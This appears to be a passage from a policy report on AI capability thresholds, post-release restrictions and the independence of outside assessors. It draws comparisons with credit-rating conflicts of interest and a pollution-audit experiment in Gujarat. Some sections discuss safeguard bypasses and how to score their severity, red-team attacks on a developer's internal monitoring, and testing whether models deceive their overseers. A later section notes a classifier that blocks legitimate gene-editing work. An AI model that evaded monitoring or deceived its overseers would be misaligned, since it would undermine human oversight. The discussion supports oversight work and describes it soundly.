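Most of the measures Anthropic's policy attaches to this threshold concern the company's own operations. They include keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, checking how models behave, and doing ambitious security research. None of these withdraws or restricts a model that is already public.

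### What a developer can still change

The options after release depend mainly on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, so every request passes through a system they can change. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines:

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger filters | The developer can screen every request | Users can run the model without them |
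| Fewer tools or lower token limits | The developer can impose them on its service | Users can supply their own tools and computation |
| Identity checks | The developer can require them for risky functions | The developer may not know who has a copy |
| Limited access | The developer can keep some functions for approved users | Anyone with a copy has every function |
| Withdrawal | Use stops when the service stops | New official downloads stop, but existing copies still work |

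For a hosted model, the mildest measure that deals with the danger is usually best. If Larch could reach 20 networks only by making many attempts, its developer could limit attempts for ordinary users and leave the rest of the service unchanged. Restricting only some users requires preparation. For example, Anthropic could not apply the June restrictions only to foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to identify them.

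A developer also needs to decide how serious a new bypass is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are drafting a common scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain.** How far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth.** How many different kinds of attack it makes possible.
- **Ease of use.** How much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
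- **Discoverability.** How easily others could find or obtain it.

Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain, since weaker models produced the same results. A bypass that worked on the first attempt for many kinds of attack would justify much stronger measures. The scale would be more credible if someone other than the affected developer assigned the scores, because a low score saves the developer money.

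If the model is open-weight, the developer can warn people and stop offering the files, and companies that host the model can add filters to their own services, but none of this affects private copies that people have already downloaded. The remaining defences are outside the model, such as fixing the software flaws it could exploit.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, therefore tried to act before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

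Some hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model much less useful. Attackers could also try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or giving it reference material. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss did not test how well restoring filtered material would work.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In the 12 days between, Moonshot could still have added safeguards or cancelled the publication. Other developers could host a model for longer before publishing its weights, so that outsiders can attack it before anyone can download it.

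### What withdrawal costs users

The June withdrawal lasted almost three weeks. Customers had no warning, because Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had to comply at once. Its other models stayed online, so many customers could switch to an older one. But a company that had built a product around Fable 5 would first have had to test whether the older model was good enough. One customer with employees in Canada sued the government to overturn the order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told businesses to consider whether they needed controls on the nationality of people using AI.

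Defenders lost access too. Mythos 5 was meant for organisations protecting important software, and the first of them got it back after two weeks. Withdrawing a model that is good at finding flaws also slows the people who fix them. That delay is justified if attackers were about to gain much more from the model than defenders, but Amazon's report was poor evidence that they were.

Milder measures also have drawbacks. Fable 5's new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. David Friedberg, founder of the agricultural company Ohalo, said a research team there had lost access to Fable for legitimate gene-editing work, without a clear explanation. The Monexus (2026) reported that the team could either accept the restriction or switch to an American or Chinese open-weight model, and that Friedberg considered the Chinese ones better. If a restriction drives users to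 models with no central safeguards, it protects less than it seems to. This matters less when the restricted model is much more dangerous than the alternatives.

Developers could reduce the disruption to users by naming a fallback model in advance, giving notice when the danger is low enough to wait, and letting verified users apply to keep a restricted function. Notice is a bad idea when it would prompt attackers to misuse the system before the restrictions take effect.

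### What happened when AIG's rating fell

A higher tier can also be expensive for the developer, especially if all its obligations begin at once. The 2008 downgrade of the American insurer AIG shows that a single change in a credit rating can have large consequences.

AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that insured banks against losses on CDOs and other securities. Many of these contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if its own credit rating fell. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, S&P lowered AIG's rating by three notches, from AA− to A−, and Moody's and Fitch lowered theirs by two. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the downgrades led to demands for another $13 billion in cash. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

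AIG reported in its accounts that its financial products business had to pay out about $32 billion in the 15 days after the downgrades, partly because the insured securities were also losing value. AIG was still rated investment grade, but under its contracts, a moderate change in the rating agencies' opinion threatened the company's survival.

A rating agency has a reason to hesitate if it knows a downgrade could ruin a company, though this doesn't prove that the agencies delayed AIG's downgrade. An AI developer has a more direct reason, because it usually decides whether its system belongs in a higher tier and also pays for the safeguards. Unlike AIG's payments, which made the company less safe, a developer's spending on safeguards makes its system safer. Obligations that start suddenly are therefore easier to defend in AI, provided the developer still looks for the evidence that would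 trigger them.

### Smaller steps and earlier preparation

One way to make reclassification less painful is to spread the obligations over several levels. Suppose the safeguards for Larch's higher tier cost $10 million. Under a single threshold, the developer pays nothing until Larch enters 20 networks and then pays the full amount. It could instead pay in three steps:

| Networks entered | New safeguard | Cost |
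|---|---|---|
| 10 | Closer monitoring of repeated attacks | $1 million |
| 15 | Identity checks for heavy users | $3 million |
| 20 | Advanced functions only for approved security teams | $6 million |

By July, when Larch entered 18 networks, the developer would already have spent $4 million. Suppose it then thought a test with 50 attempts had an even chance of taking Larch past 20. Running the test would have an expected cost of $3 million, compared with $5 million under the single threshold. These figures are invented, but any similar division of the costs would give the developer less reason to avoid the test. It would also give users some protection earlier.

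More levels mean more boundaries to argue about, and at each one a chance difference of one or two networks could change a system's level. Small steps help only when capability grows gradually. A new scaffold, or a late discovery that Larch could have entered 26 networks all along, would still bring all the remaining obligations into force at once. Anthropic's policy says that earlier thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible for automated research, but it does not define any.

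Preparing safeguards in advance also helps with sudden changes. The safety-margin formula adds the time needed to put safeguards in place to the time between reviews. With six-monthly reviews and capability doubling every 3.6 months, a developer that needs three months to build its safeguards must start below the threshold by a factor of 2^(9/3.6), or about 5.7. If it can switch them on immediately, the factor falls to 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2.

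Anthropic (2026) has prepared this way before. In October 2024 it published plans for stronger filters, access checks and security, and first used them in May 2025 for a new model, Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower research threshold, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out confidently. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. The company had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway. This made it matter much less whether the model was slightly above or below the threshold.

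Advance preparation costs money even if the system never reaches the threshold, and old safeguards may not stop new attacks. Some of the work is useful in any case. Identity checks and separate levels of access, for example, would let a developer restrict one dangerous function without shutting down the whole model. A regulator could require developers of hosted models to show before release that they can do this, and to test it periodically. For open-weight models, the same requirement would have to apply before the developer publishes the weights.

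## Are ratings less reliable when the rated company pays for them?

An AI developer that judges its own system saves money by keeping it in a lower tier. A credit rating agency is separate from the issuer it rates, but the issuer usually chooses and pays the agency, so the agency also has a reason to be lenient. The evidence suggests that this arrangement raises some ratings, mainly when a client is valuable or a security is hard to judge, but it doesn't show that investor-paid ratings are better in general. The clearest evidence on how to fix such a conflict comes from pollution audits in India.

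### Why issuers began to pay

John Moody began selling ratings of railway bonds to investors in 1909, and investors remained the rating agencies' main customers for about sixty years. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974.

White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, gives several possible reasons for the change but considers none of them firmly established:

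- Photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a rating manual that only one of them had bought.
- The railway company Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970, which made investors nervous and gave sound issuers more reason to pay for proof of their quality.
- Regulators had restricted what banks could hold according to ratings, so an issuer needed a good rating to reach many buyers.
- A rating is useful to both sides of the market, so an agency can charge either one.

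The regulatory reason goes back to the 1930s, when American regulators told banks to buy only investment-grade bonds. According to Demos' *Reforming Rating Agencies*, such a rating became "a kind of license" to sell or hold certain securities. Even before issuers paid the agencies, big institutional investors were powerful customers who also tried to use their influence.

### Pleasing the client

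In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model an agency that knows a security is bad but can call it good. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it:

1. The agency studies the security and proposes a rating.
2. If the rating is good, the issuer pays and publishes it. If it is bad, the issuer can refuse and try another agency.
3. Some investors take the published rating at face value and pay more for the security.
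4. If the security later fails, investors may realise that the agency misled them, and the agency loses future business.

The agency gains from inflating the rating when *F* > *qR*, where *F* is the income it would lose by being strict, *q* is the chance of exposure and *R* is the value of its reputation. Suppose *F* is $500,000 and *R* is $20 million. If the chance of exposure is 2%, inflating the rating has an expected cost of $400,000, which is less than the income it protects. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost rises to $2 million, and the agency does better by rating honestly.

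These figures are invented, but they show why the model predicts more rating inflation in a boom. Few securities fail, so an agency that inflates its ratings is less likely to be exposed, and there is more new business to win. A client that brings dozens of deals also has more influence over the agency than one that issues a single bond. Competition can increase inflation further, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to another.

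### Shopping among honest raters

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that agencies report what they believe but make random errors. In their model, the issuer collects several ratings and publishes the highest one.

Suppose a company deserves BB+, one notch below investment grade. It asks three agencies, whose errors are independent. Each has a 50% chance of getting the rating right, a 25% chance of rating the company one notch too low and a 25% chance of rating it one notch too high, at BBB−. The chance that none of the three rates it too high is 0.75³, or about 42%. The company therefore has a 58% chance of getting an investment-grade rating that it doesn't deserve:

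| Agencies asked | Chance of an investment-grade rating | Average error in the published rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | None |
| 2 | 44% | 0.38 notches too high |
| 3 | 58% | 0.56 notches too high |
| 5 | 76% | 0.76 notches too high |

Investors see only the best of the three ratings. If they saw all three, they could average them and get a more accurate estimate than any single agency provides. They could allow for the average error if they knew that every issuer had asked three agencies, but in practice they don't know which issuers have shopped around, and discounting every rating would penalise issuers that asked only one agency.

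Shopping for ratings inflates them more when the agencies disagree more. If the agencies' errors were two notches instead of one, the average error with three agencies would double to about 1.1 notches. If the agencies always agreed, a company would gain nothing by shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp therefore expect more inflation for complex securities such as CDOs than for simple bonds, and they expect it to increase as agencies are added.

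The two mechanisms need different remedies. Publishing every opinion would deal with shopping among honest agencies, but it wouldn't stop an agency that wants to please its client from giving a high opinion from the start.

### What happened when S&P changed its customers

The two agencies began charging issuers four years apart, which created a natural experiment. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the quality of borrowers could not easily explain a change in how their ratings differed.

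When S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, for which S&P had more reason to be lenient. A general shift in S&P's standards would not easily explain that pattern.

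But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. An issuer under contract with an agency may share more confidential information, which could correct ratings that had been too low. Issuers with more optimistic issuer-paid ratings tended to have higher profits later, and issuer-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting default after the change. S&P may have become more lenient with its clients while also learning more about them.

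More recent evidence also suggests that a client's value to the agency matters. In *The Issuer-Pays Rating Model and Ratings Inflation* (2011), Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A direct test would also use the fees, but agencies generally do not disclose them, as *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* points out.

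### Are investor-paid ratings better?

Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers. Moody's changed its ratings less often. It was also slower to identify issuers at risk of default, even after the researchers allowed for its preference for stable ratings. Rapid Ratings also ranked issuers more accurately by their risk of default.

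The two agencies differ in method as well as in who pays them. Rapid Ratings relies on a statistical model of companies' accounts, whereas Moody's relies heavily on its analysts' judgement. Moody's experiment with computer-generated ratings, which had nothing to do with who paid, also produced slightly more accurate rankings and much more frequent changes. Some of Rapid Ratings' advantage could therefore come from its method.

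In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found mixed results. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. Since issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, this suggests that who pays does not alone determine the quality of ratings.

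The agencies differed more clearly in how they updated their ratings. Qin and Zhou found that Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once. Subscribers pay for continuing information, so an agency that depends on them has good reason to keep its ratings current, while an issuer has much less reason to want its own decline reported promptly.

Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2019), in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, found that investor-paid agencies' lead over issuer-paid agencies in changing ratings weakened after American reforms began in 2002. Each group's changes then helped to predict the other's. Issuer-paid agencies had kept the same payment model, so closer scrutiny may have been enough to make them faster.

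### Competition from different kinds of rater

More competition among rating agencies could help investors by giving them a second opinion, or hurt them by giving issuers another place to seek a higher rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied this using Fitch's growth from a small third agency into a serious competitor of S&P and Moody's. They compared industries in which Fitch's market share grew by different amounts. As its share rose, S&P's and Moody's ratings also rose, but they became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default.

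*Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found the opposite effect from an investor-paid competitor, Egan-Jones. After Egan-Jones began to cover a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more responsive to its credit risk, and S&P's rating changes carried more information for investors.

Fitch competed for issuers' fees, so S&P could lose business to it by being strict. Egan-Jones did not compete for those fees, but its ratings could show investors that S&P had been too slow or too generous. Plausibly, then, a second opinion helps most when the rated company can't buy it. Neither result is as strong as one from a randomised experiment. For example, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and may have added some just as investors and S&P began watching them more closely.

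### Adjustments to CDO ratings

The conflict could more easily affect ratings of CDOs, because agencies combined a model with their own judgement to rate them. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared, for 916 CDOs, the share of each deal that one leading agency rated AAA with the share its main model supported. The agency often made adjustments that enlarged the AAA tranche, which made the deal more profitable for the bank selling it.

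The adjustments alone prove little, because judgement can improve a model's answer. But Griffin and Tang could not explain them with the features that should have mattered, and the largest ones went to CDOs whose AAA tranches would have been smallest under the model. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. If the analysts had added useful information that the model lacked, those CDOs should have done no worse than others.

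In an earlier paper, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing CDOs made more accurate judgements than the team that rated new ones and dealt with the business side. The difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Some of the agency's staff therefore understood the risk better than its published ratings showed.

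These results fit the idea that agencies tried to please clients, but they don't measure how much of the 2008 failure was caused by this. The agencies also had poor models of how loans fail together and too few people monitoring old ratings, and an agency paid by investors could have had both problems.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Researchers can rarely assign credit raters at random. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the Indian state of Gujarat allowed environmental auditors to be assigned at random.

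Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Under the system's safeguards, an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800), so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

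The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts, each of which had a weakness on its own:

| Part | Purpose | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Plants cannot choose a lenient auditor | A low fee would still encourage auditors to skip the work |
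| A fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool | Pay does not depend on pleasing the plant | Auditors could keep the money and still report falsely |
| Unannounced repeat checks on 20% of readings | False reports become risky | Plants that choose their auditors would still favour lenient ones |
| A bonus for accuracy, in the second year only | Careful measurement pays better | Nobody could calculate accuracy without the repeat checks |

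Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit and at the same place in the plant. Near the end of the second year, they also checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

#### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat checks, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit. The auditors seem to have invented numbers just low enough to pass. Across all air and water pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

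The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. But for particles, 39% of its audit readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants in the new system. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came simply from more honest firms joining, and suggests that much of the dishonesty under the old system came from the way plants hired and paid auditors.

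#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants combined.

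The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Honest reports changed what a plant did only if the plant expected a serious penalty, which helps explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants that exceeded it but were at less than one and a half times the limit.

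A few very high readings in the old system also affect the average. Capping the most extreme values would shrink the estimated reduction from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues considered the high readings genuine because the plants that produced them had histories of violations and high readings for other pollutants. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, using uncertain figures for the harm from pollution.

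#### Which part worked?

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid and how much from paying enough for the work, because the central payment was nearly twice the usual price.

The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. When it started, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system, with no similar jump at the other plants, which suggests the bonus made reports more accurate. But it started on the same date for every plant in the new system, so the researchers could infer its separate effect only from the timing. Some other change at the start of the second year could have contributed to the jump.

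The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the whole package works, but only weak evidence for any one part. It doesn't show that paying auditors from a central pool would by itself reduce false reports by 80%. The result may also not last, since auditors and the people checking them could learn to collude over time.

### What Gujarat kept

The state regulator approved the changes in 2012 but needed a court's permission and didn't introduce them until January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed fee.

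3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reported that officials in Gujarat still reviewed audit reports themselves instead of sending independent experts to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the suggestions that seemed feasible and left the rest for later. 3ie suggested that limited staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. Without repeat checks, a randomly assigned auditor can still save money by inventing a reading, so Gujarat may not have gotten the full benefit seen in the experiment.

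India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. The Environment Audit Rules of August 2025, from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require random assignment of auditors to projects but leave fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which could let companies choose their own auditors unless the guidelines prevent it. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns more generally that unclear authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

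### The case for letting issuers pay

Rating agencies' main defence is that their business depends on investors believing them. A single corporate bond brings in a small part of an agency's income, so it would be foolish to risk its reputation for one fee. Issuer payment also lets agencies publish ratings for free, so small investors can see them. According to *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026), the fact that issuer payment has lasted despite its known drawbacks suggests that it has economic benefits, though investor-paid research has lasted too.

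This defence is fairly convincing for ordinary corporate ratings, which have ranked issuers well for decades. It is weaker for mortgage securities. A few banks brought many of those deals, so losing one client could cost an agency a lot. The securities were also new, so investors had no long record they could use to spot inflated ratings quickly.

The penalties also came late. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion to settle US government claims over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes critics' view that issuer payment distorts ratings to the extent that fear of reputational damage and regulatory penalties doesn't prevent it. A penalty that comes eight or ten years later does little to deter a manager whose bonus depends on this year's deals.

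Investors also have interests in the ratings they pay for. A fund that owns a bond loses money if the bond's rating falls, while a fund that wants to buy the bond cheaply, or has bet against it, would gain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings favoured the position of the investor paying for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it.

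An investor-paid agency would have less reason to favour any one subscriber if it had thousands on both sides of the market than if it depended on a few large funds. But subscribers can leak its ratings, and such leaks may have helped end the original investor-pays system. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that removing the incentive to inflate would not by itself make them accurate. An agency also needs a reason to do careful work, which Gujarat's accuracy bonus provided.

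### What became of the reforms

Governments have mostly tried to limit the conflict without changing who pays.

In 2008, the three largest agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their early work on mortgage securities even if the issuer then hired someone else. An agency would no longer go unpaid for that work because it gave an unwelcome opinion. It could still lose the client's next deal, so the agreement reduced only part of the pressure in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model.

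Since 2010, American rules have required a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured security, such as a CDO, to make the same information available to other agencies, so that they can publish ratings nobody ordered. They have rarely done so, because analysing a complex security is expensive and no one pays for the result. In 2009 the SEC also proposed making issuers disclose preliminary ratings they had obtained from other agencies. This would have directly addressed ratings shopping, but the SEC never adopted it.

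The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added regular inspections of the agencies and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, so that investors would rely less on ratings. That reliance proved hard to end. The Federal Reserve used the major agencies' ratings in 2020 to decide which corporate bonds it could buy during the pandemic, as the Progressive Policy Institute noted at the time.

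The European Union tried rotation, which limits how long an issuer can keep the same agency. The European Commission proposed a broad rule in 2011, but the final 2013 law covered only re-securitisations (securities built from other securitised debt), usually with a four-year limit. Few such securities appeared after the financial crisis, and the EU has banned most new ones since 2019. The rule has therefore covered almost no securities, so it provides little evidence about whether rotation works.

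Gujarat's old audit system suggests that rotating auditors may not be enough. It limited an auditor to three years at the same plant, but its reports were still largely false. Rotation ends a long relationship, but the next auditor also needs clients and can win them by being lenient. Rotation might work better if someone other than the client chose the next auditor.

Senator Al Franken made the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for his plan to have a board assign a rating agency to each new structured security, taking past accuracy into account. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a requirement that the SEC study the idea. SEC staff published the study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but the SEC did not create an assignment system, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. According to the Progressive Policy Institute,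 two SEC advisory committees were looking at the agencies' payment models again when the pandemic began.

Coffee (2010) argued soon after the Act passed that piecemeal reforms could not remove the conflict. One alternative Coffee set out was a system in which subscribers pay and agencies have to compete for investors' favour. The later record supports Coffee's criticism better than it supports this alternative, because the evidence on investor-paid ratings is mixed.

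Assigning rating agencies would also be harder than assigning pollution auditors. An assigned agency has less reason to please the issuer, but it may also have less reason to work hard, so the board would need to judge its accuracy. In Gujarat, somebody could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again about ten days later. To check credit ratings, the board might have to wait years for enough defaults, and the agency could rate hundreds more securities in that time. Testing an AI system's capabilities is closer to measuring a chimney, because a second team with the same access can repeat the test within weeks.

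## How independent are the outside assessors of AI systems?

An outside assessor may depend on a developer for fees, access to models and data, or future jobs and contracts. METR and the government institutes that test AI models do not take fees from developers, but they still need access to unreleased models and confidential data, which developers can usually refuse to give.

### Who pays the assessors

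METR relies on donations from foundations, individuals and the UK's AISI, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model use. It now also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an older post that METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half its funding and none came from senior decision-makers.

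According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore pay for its own use of public models if it had to, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records.

Donors can also be biased. METR's mission starts from the possibility that humanity loses control of AI, and donors who share that concern might reward alarming findings. METR's recent work shows little sign of this. In November, for example, it agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

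AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies funded by taxpayers, so they depend less on fees from developers, but ministers and officials can change their priorities. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so developers have a reason to cooperate with CAISI that they do not have with AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the terms of American testing.

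Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive the people in charge of them, has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Gray Swan is a security company, so the developers whose models it tests can also be its customers. This overlap is the nearest equivalent in AI to the issuer-pays arrangement in credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate their debt.

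Regular checks of released models are not the main work of METR or AISI. METR's 2026 publications are mostly evaluations before release, reviews of companies' risk reports, and attempts to get past companies' internal monitoring. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 existing models in January, and AISI has tested models with larger token budgets, but both organizations were studying how to measure capability rather than checking whether a model's risk tier was still correct.

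### Who controls what an assessor publishes

METR's terms vary by project. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents inside four companies. METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release, and spent late summer and autumn studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

| METR's work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
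| Frontier Risk Report | The most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence could appear |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final text |
| Study of Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

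The details of the companies' approval come from METR's posts, as copied in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The details of the interviews come from Bot Mutiny.

A right to edit is harder for readers to judge than a right to redact, because an assessor can mark redactions but edits leave no trace. METR's sign-off protects it from having to publish something it thinks is false, but protects it less against softer wording. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn that a company that controls publication can manipulate even a hired consultant's work, citing the audit of the hiring-software company HireVue.

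Redactions have sometimes mattered little. Sato, who works at METR, listed what the organisation had cut from its evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report. None of this affected the conclusions. METR similarly said that the redactions in its Frontier Risk Report were unimportant to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

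The redactions in the November study mattered more because they covered most of METR's best evidence. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since rivals would want evidence about what makes AI research faster, and faster rivals could increase the danger. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation most where another expert might have reached a different one.

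In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, describes a general problem with asking outsiders to "verify" safety. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because readers know the accounting rules behind it, but an AI assessor's verdict means much less without the evidence. If the evidence has to stay secret, a developer could show it to a second assessor, who could at least report whether they agreed with the first.

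Private access is still worth having. METR read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and could therefore tell the public that the company had been less sure than its published wording suggested.

### Can the need for access make an assessor lenient?

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model of rating agencies can be adapted to an assessor that charges no fee. In place of the lost fee *F*, let *V* be the value of access to the assessor's work and *a* the chance that a candid report ends that access. The assessor gains from softening its findings when

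*aV* > *qR*,

where *q* is again the chance of exposure and *R* the value of its reputation. Suppose access is worth $5 million to the assessor. With the earlier figures of 2% for *q* and $20 million for *R*, exposure has an expected cost of $400,000, so softening pays only if *a* is above 8%. The numbers are invented, but they show that refusing fees does not settle the matter. It also depends on how likely developers are to shut out their critics.

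METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that this chance has been low. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) published its view that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought, among other criticisms, that Anthropic's staff survey had too small a sample and provided little evidence about the overall risk.

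Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. It shared the private August report, let METR study its research for eleven weeks, and in October gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR disagreed with the company again in November, over the research threshold.

This is good evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic openly, but it covers only one assessor and one developer. Outsiders cannot see any criticism that METR decided not to press. A developer also gains credibility from an assessor that sometimes disagrees with it, so it may tolerate moderate criticism but still react badly to a finding that would stop a release.

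A developer can easily refuse to give an outside assessor access, as AISI's experience shows. In September, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although METR had access for ten business days. Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons when ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and nothing suggests that it was punishing AISI for an earlier finding. British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

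The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. AISI was not shut out of the industry, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, but Anthropic's refusal left it unable to check one of the most capable new models before release.

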